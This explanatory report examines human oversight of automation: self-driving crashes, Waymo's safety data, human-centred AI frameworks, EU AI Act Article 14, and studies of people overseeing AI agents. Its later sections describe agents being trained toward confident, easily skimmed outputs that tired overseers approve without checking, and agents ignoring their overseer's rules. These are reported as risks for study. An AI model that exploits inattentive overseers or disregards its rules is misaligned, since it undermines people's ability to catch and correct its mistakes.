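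The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off. Their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow considerably before hitting it.

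The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. A camera pointed at the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The operator in Tempe had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

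### Who answered for it

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she admitted the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

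The operator chose to watch television, so she was partly responsible. But Uber knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them in less than a year even though it seldom checked. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, Uber relied on a human backup and did too little to make sure that it would work.

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that warned them when they looked away. It also found a different radar frequency, which let it turn Volvo's emergency braking back on. These changes improved supervision and added automation. The emergency braking would have helped even if the operator had still been watching television.

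### Tesla and the attentive driver

Unlike Google, Tesla sold Level 2 automation to the public, beginning with Autopilot in 2015. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after examining 956 crashes. It set aside about half of them, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit more slowly. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible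 for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit software that drivers could use so freely. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

These figures show how drivers crashed while using Autopilot, but not whether they crashed more often than other drivers, because NHTSA did not compare crashes per mile.

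Weaker evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from 2015 to 2025. Distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of partly automated cars and 9.8% in crashes of other vehicles. Fatigue made up 18.5% and 12.1%, respectively. Journalists may look harder for a distracted driver when a car has automation, so the true difference could be smaller.

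In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, after further crashes in updated cars, and noted that owners could reverse part of the remedy. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a death in 2019, when the driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. Responsibility was divided more evenly than in the Tempe criminal case.

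Tesla has since tried to remove the driver too. It opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars there with no employee on board. The version it was then selling to car owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was still Level 2. NHTSA began investigating that version in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that it would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. This relaxes the driver's supervision even though Tesla has not yet taken over responsibility for the driving.

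### Steering together

Some researchers think the trouble with Level 2 is that the driver and the machine take turns. Sheridan and Verplank called this trading control, and contrasted it with sharing control, in which both work on the same task at the same time. In a car with haptic shared control, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has chosen. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it without switching the system off. Some lane-keeping systems already work roughly like this.

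David Abbink and Joost de Winter argued about the two approaches in front of students at Delft University of Technology for about ten years. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out both positions and an attempt to reconcile them.

Abbink argues that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and feel what the automation is doing will notice its limits and stay in practice. He compares this to riding a horse, where horse and rider feel each other's intentions. His best evidence is a simulator experiment in which the automation silently failed just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, and all those who had handed over control ran off it. He accepts that traded control works in aviation, where pilots are trained professionals and usually have more time, but he thinks it is unsuitable for ordinary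 drivers.

De Winter replies that a silent failure just before a curve would be extremely unlucky, and that shared steering has only small benefits in normal driving. In one study, drivers strayed from the centre of a narrow lane by an average of 7.4 cm with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106.

His stronger argument is about emergencies. He used results from a simulator in which cars had to swerve around a pedestrian, and assumed that the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. For 1,000 emergencies, he calculated 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control and pushed the wheel hard, and 228 if it pushed gently. Drivers who kept some control often prevented the car from avoiding the pedestrian.

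Abbink and de Winter each chose a situation that suited his case. Abbink's curve is about what happens when automation stops, while de Winter's swerve is about whether a person should interfere with automation that works. The 99% figure is also an assumption. Abbink would exclude emergency braking from the comparison because it does something drivers cannot do in time. De Winter regards this as dismissing an inconvenient success.

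Petermeijer concluded that the choice between sharing control and taking turns depends on how much warning the automation can give. On a simple road it can give plenty, so taking turns is safe. Where it may fail without notice, the driver should keep steering. He also warned that drivers who share control might stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel, but found little evidence either way.

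The two debaters disagreed less than it seemed. Abbink accepted that traded control is best once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is driving. His proposal is for cars whose driver is still responsible, as at Level 2.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2022 Abbink argued that driverless cars needed test drivers nearly everywhere to catch their failures. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 with no human driver in the car, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

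In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covering the first 56.7 million miles. They reported that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists 82% less frequent. The company has since applied the same methods to its longer record. The intervals below follow from its crash counts if we treat the human benchmark as exact.

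| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The benchmark comes from police records for the same areas and kinds of road, excluding motorways. The researchers weight it towards the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

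Waymo's employees did the analysis, but they used crash reports that the law requires and published the data so that others could repeat the work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partially checks their results by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file such reports. It also finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. It cannot show how often the cars crash, because it doesn't use mileage.

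A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would do better than average. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. However, a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million Waymo miles with claims against people driving recent models. Injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

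We still know little about deaths. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so we would expect only three or four in 271 million miles of average driving. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars run only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. We therefore can't tell from the results how the cars would do on a snowy country lane. A Waymo could also contribute to a death without a collision, by delaying an ambulance. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the crash data.

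None of this comes close to accounting for an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that removing the driver has made travel safer on the streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo's automation seems to cope with difficult streets much better than Petermeijer expected in 2022, when he sketched automation doing best on simple roads and people doing best in dense city traffic. Human drivers' rate of injury crashes in the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, at 6.71 and 1.95 per million miles. Waymo's rates in the same cities are 0.67 and 0.56. Police reporting may differ between the two cities.

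### The people who help from a distance

In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe Waymo's service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". But when a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a road half closed by cones, it can send a question to a remote human agent, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a route. The software keeps doing the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 agents were on duty at any time, for some 3,000 cars.

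So part of the operator's job has moved to an office and changed. Remote agents don't have to watch for rare failures, because the car calls them. Like a driver who suddenly has to take over, they start without knowing the situation, but the car can usually wait while they work it out. The software, rather than the agent, is responsible for preventing last-second collisions, and the crash record suggests that it does this better than people do.

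Under the new arrangement, many cars can need help from the same few agents at once, which would not happen with a driver in every car. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that the answers were late, and stationary cars blocked traffic. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so if 500 arrive together the last answer will take more than three and a half minutes. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which means they would send agents fewer requests.

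Some of the remaining jobs are simpler. A Waymo car cannot drive off with a door open, and passengers sometimes forget to shut one. In early 2026 the company confirmed that it was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to go and close these doors. This is a clear case of leftover allocation, although few people would want to keep a driver in every car to avoid it.

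## Human-centred AI and the oversight of AI agents since 2019

While Waymo was removing human drivers from its cars, other organisations were promising to put people at the centre of AI. In 2019 Stanford University opened an Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines for a "human-centric" approach. Such statements gave designers little guidance on what to build. Shneiderman (2020) was more specific, arguing in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers should often combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control.

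### Two scales instead of one

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels had limited designers' thinking. On a single scale, more automation means less human control, so designers believe they must give up one to get the other. He saw the same mistake in SAE's levels for cars. He therefore put automation and human control on separate axes.

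| Device | Automation | Human control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | High | Low | It has to inflate before anyone could react |
| Piano | Low | High | The player wants to master the instrument |
| Surgical robot | High | High | The machine refines movements that the surgeon directs |

Shneiderman thought the right levels of human control and automation depended on the task. He accepted low human control for tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear in a car, and low automation for activities that people enjoy mastering. For complicated work in changing conditions, he wanted high levels of both, as in the surgical robot. He warned against excessive automation, citing MCAS on the 737 MAX, and against excessive human control. To prevent the latter, he recommended interlocks, such as the one that stops a pilot from using reverse thrust until the landing gear senses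 the ground.

The surgical robot avoids the trade-off because the surgeon and the machine do different things. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the machine makes the cut more precise. Similarly, a camera can focus by itself while the photographer chooses the subject. Within a single function such as focusing, though, giving the machine more control still leaves the person with less. The two scales describe a whole job well, but designers still have to divide the job into functions and assign each one to the person or the machine.

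Human control is also hard to judge from a design. The pilots of the Lion Air 737 that crashed could in principle switch MCAS off, but this was little use because they had never heard of it.

Speed is a harder test for the framework. Shneiderman accepted that airbags and pacemakers leave no time for a person to intervene, but much slower machines can also take more actions than people can check. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files or sending messages. Suppose an agent corrects a company's customer records at 20 changes a minute, and an employee needs 15 seconds to check each one. The employee can check only four changes a minute, so the company would have to run the agent at a fifth of its speed to have them all checked. The framework's two scales are therefore no longer independent if control means approving each action.

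The employee can still have other kinds of control. The company could limit which records the agent may change, require approval before it deletes anything, and keep copies so that someone can undo an hour of bad work. Shneiderman gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading programs lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers could often repair the damage if they had adequate logs. Such controls work however fast the agent acts, but only if someone foresaw the harm or can reverse it.

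### An objection to the name

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Olivia Guest (2025), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to do some human mental work. This includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, who woke people for work by tapping on their windows. Since AI under this definition is always a relationship with people, calling some of it "human-centred" does not distinguish it from other AI.

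Guest instead classifies the relationship between a person and a device by its effect on the person's abilities. She calls it enhancement if it helps them, replacement if it leaves them unaffected, and displacement if it harms them. The same device can affect people differently. A calculator saves time for an adult who can add, but it can prevent a child from learning how. On this view, a device's place on Shneiderman's two scales also depends on who uses it.

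She also objects that talk of intelligent machines hides the people the machines depend on, such as the badly paid workers who refine a chatbot's answers. Waymo's remote agents are a milder example, since customers seldom see them.

The point about hidden labour is good, but the argument about the name is weaker. Designers who call their work human-centred usually mean that they started from people's needs, and two systems can depend equally on people while only one was designed that way. Guest's categories are also hard to apply. She labels an adult's calculator a replacement in one place and probably an enhancement in another, though she allows the categories to overlap. Because displacement is harmful by definition, we have to know whether a tool does harm before we can classify it.

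### When a person and an AI beat either alone

Much human-centred AI is based on the assumption that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone. This is difficult to achieve because the person may overrule correct answers as well as mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person checks its answers. The person corrects five of the ten mistakes but wrongly overrules eight of the 90 correct answers, so the pair gets 87 right. If the person alone would have got 80 right, the pair does better than the person but worse than the AI.

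A person who checks an AI's answers improves accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the share of wrong answers they correct must be more than nine times the share of right answers they spoil. At 99% accuracy, it must be more than 99 times. As the AI becomes more accurate, a person whose checking used to help can therefore start to reduce accuracy, even if they check as well as before.

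In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

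Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination was still worse, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

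Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports designs like Shneiderman's surgical robot more than having a person check everything the AI does. But it is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The comparison is a little unfair to the combination of person and AI, because the researchers identify the better performer from the results. If the two are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the analysis then compares the combination with whichever was luckier. An employer has to choose between them before seeing the results. This bias could explain part of the shortfall where the person and the AI are close, but not where the AI is far ahead.

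### Mammograms and written cases

A Swedish breast-screening trial successfully divided the work between AI and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, the AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

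The percentages come from two counts, the cancers that doctors found at screening and those that appeared later, before the next screening was due.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Appeared later | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have appeared years later or never caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment. It is strong evidence that dividing the work this way finds more cancers with less labour, but it cannot show what the radiologists added, because no group was screened by AI alone.

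In a trial with written medical cases, access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, hardly improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, which the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI* published in 2026, describes the same pattern in other tests of complex medical reasoning. It points out that many participants had never used an advanced AI system, so practice might help. It also compares the tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning from the rest of a doctor's work. A written case gives the reader facts that someone had to get by questioning and examining a patient. The results are good evidence that doctors often fail to take correct advice, but weaker evidence that a hospital could do without them.

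For some narrow tasks, AI already works without a specialist. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an automatic system detected 87.2% of cases of eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the healthy patients, meeting the trial's targets. But when outside researchers tested a model that hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital therefore needs to test each system on its own patients before deciding how much human checking to drop.

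### What an overseer needs

Having someone watch an AI system makes it safer only if that person can see a problem and do something about it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say that to monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a practical action that deals with the risk must be available.

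Oversight fails if the person responsible either does not notice a problem or cannot act on it. The operator in the Uber test car had the authority and the controls to stop it, but she was not looking at the road. A machinist who hears a bad cut but is not allowed to change the program notices the problem but cannot correct it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight between people who work on different timescales. A radiologist can correct a single report immediately. A developer watching thousands of results might notice that the system is becoming less accurate, and a compliance officer can demand changes if it breaks the rules. Some harms are visible only in the totals, as when a hiring system rejects far too many people from one group even though each rejection may look reasonable. When Gaube's team applied their framework to a hiring case, they also found that two official overseers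 might each leave a problem to the other.

Thomas Herrmann argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) that people should be able to change what a system does for a short time or in one case, without shutting it down or redesigning it. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while small children walk past. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver could briefly steer by hand or tell the car to turn earlier this once. The automation then resumes by itself, so the driver can't forget to switch it back on.

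People can also learn about the system by intervening. If an AI system recommends replacing a factory pump because its pressure is fluctuating, an operator with a spare ready might wait to see whether the pump fails. The operator could also raise the warning threshold and check whether the system would still have caught earlier failures.

Herrmann gives AI more independence than Shneiderman does. He expects people to live with too many automatic processes to control continuously, so he wants them to intervene only occasionally. If people have to intervene all the time, he thinks someone should reconfigure or replace the system. His approach still depends on a person noticing the children or the tree. Automatic resumption is also a mode change that nobody orders at that moment, like those that surprised the 737 pilots, so the display has to make it obvious.

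### Article 14 and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people overseeing these systems must be able to do. Most of these abilities correspond to items on Gaube's list.

| What oversight needs | What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do |
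|---|---|
| Relevant information arrives in time | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it |
| The overseer notices it | Detect anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Interpret the output, using the available tools |
| The overseer is able and willing to act | Decide not to use the system, or override its output |
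| A practical action exists | Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure |

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the law sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and no limit on how many decisions one person may have to check.

The requirement to stay aware of overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias, is probably the weakest, because knowing about a bias doesn't give someone the time or independent information to correct for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors trained in how such systems work.

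Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the law that made the change came into force on 27 July 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the EU wanted the necessary technical standards and support to be ready first.

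### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can keep doing the job that such laws give them. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, approving its actions and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces text faster than the person can read it and keeps asking for permission, so the person starts approving without looking. The person then loses touch with the work and may lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for process plants.

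Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider, because an autopilot in 1983 didn't learn from the pilot's inattention. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in further training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users are then less likely to check carefully, so their next approvals are even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this loop in a working product.

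They propose six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Add useful friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's |
| Choose which decisions need a person | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together |
| Monitor the oversight | The employer plants known errors and checks whether overseers catch them |
| Train people | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
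| Manage workload | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design the role | People who gain from an approval do not give it |

Planted errors are a promising remedy because they measure oversight directly and give overseers something to find. Airports have long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. However, estimating an overseer's detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If an overseer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the data to judge staff.

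Friction could make oversight worse if designers add it everywhere, because people who are asked more questions approve more requests out of fatigue. Designers who add friction also need to ask people about fewer things.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent takes actions, and people have to follow its plan as it unfolds. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say these will not solve the problem because reading them takes the attention that using agents wears down. To the objection that AI will become trustworthy enough to need no oversight, they reply that nobody has shown this yet.

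Mitchell and colleagues' claim about approvals by tired overseers is better supported than their claim about lasting loss of skill, for which the evidence is still thin and the endoscopy studies conflict. Even if both claims are right, an organisation wouldn't necessarily be safer without agents. An agent with a tired overseer might still make fewer mistakes than an alert person doing the work by hand, and Mitchell and colleagues don't compare the two.

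La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, also argue that keeping a worker involved is not safe in itself. They used an AI model to generate 8,356 scenarios in which something goes wrong when agents do or assist with office tasks. Loss of skill and oversight made up 21.3% of the scenarios, mostly in jobs where the agent helps a worker instead of replacing them. Workers from ten occupations found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but because a model generated them, the 21.3% figure doesn't measure how often these problems occur in workplaces.

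### Twice the code and fewer readers

Software companies have given agents more work than most other employers have, so the effects on oversight should appear there early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer completed. Ten months later that number had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of the code changes to AI.

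The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the company's code than to add a feature there. This is evidence against the fear that agents would quickly fill the company's software with obvious faults.

People were checking much less of the code, however.

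| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes also tripled. For every 100 changes at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were about 310 changes, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many as at the start. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

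A revert records only a fault that someone noticed and chose to undo. It does not capture faults that developers repair instead, or faults that stay hidden for a year. Reverts also do not show whether the code is becoming harder to change, or whether anyone still understands it. If fewer people read the code, they may also find fewer faults to revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the cost of maintenance.

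The study therefore supports part of Mitchell's argument but does not show the harm she expects. Oversight became thinner in some respects, but after accounting for size, author and month, AI-written changes received slightly more human comments than others and were about as likely to get a human review. The automatic reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the old human reviews may have caught little. The company could find out by having experts examine a random sample of changes from 2024 and 2026 in depth and count the faults.

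The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on code changes with traceable AI use as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, and some of those probably involved AI that left no trace. AI tends to write longer changes, so comments per line could fall even if each change got as much attention as before, though longer changes also give reviewers more to check.

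### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Few researchers have asked what it is like to oversee AI month after month. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week, every tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant and comment on how it had behaved.

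The tutors could cope with the workload and liked choosing how to do the work, but they found it repetitive. They were unsure how the assistant was supposed to behave and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once. The tutors valued the filter and the sharing, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that an interface cannot make overseers feel that they have an effect if the organisation doesn't act on what they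 report.

The study was small and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It does suggest an easy remedy, which is to tell overseers what their comments led to. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this would also teach them how the system behaves.

### The case for checking less

Organisations can give overseers less to check instead of trying to make them more alert. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should oversee capable agents mostly before and after the agents do their work. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the time the agent was supposed to save if she approved every reply, but would miss the individual messages that matter if she looked only at monthly totals.

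Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent write down rules, priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask her. The agent then works alone within these limits. Afterwards she reads its records, including its reasons for difficult choices, and improves the rules. This is close to Sheridan's supervisory control, but it moves most of the overseer's effort from monitoring to planning and learning. Baum and colleagues think the approach could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, although courts have not had a chance to decide.

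One reason to agree with them is that the more accurate an agent is, the more easily a person does harm by overruling it, and the rarer the mistakes that person has to watch for. Waymo's record also shows that removing a constant human supervisor can be much safer where the automation is good enough. But crashes are fairly easy to count, whereas an agent's mistake in a letter or a contract may go unnoticed for months, so the agent's owner may not know how accurate it is.

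Baum and colleagues accept that their method can fail if the group leader leaves out a rule, the agent misreads or breaks one, or the leader misses a problem when she inspects the records. They hold her answerable for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Billings said that people should not be responsible for what they cannot control, and this arrangement is consistent with his principle only if her rules govern what the agent does. If the agent ignores them because of how its developer trained it, the developer should answer for that.

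The group leader can use a rough calculation to decide which messages to check. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in one message out of 200, she catches half of the mistakes she sees, and each check takes 45 seconds. On average, she catches one mistake in every 400 checks, which take five hours. Catching a wrong meeting time is rarely worth five hours of her work. A message that gives unpublished results to a journalist could do her far more harm, so she should make the agent ask her before it writes to any journalist.
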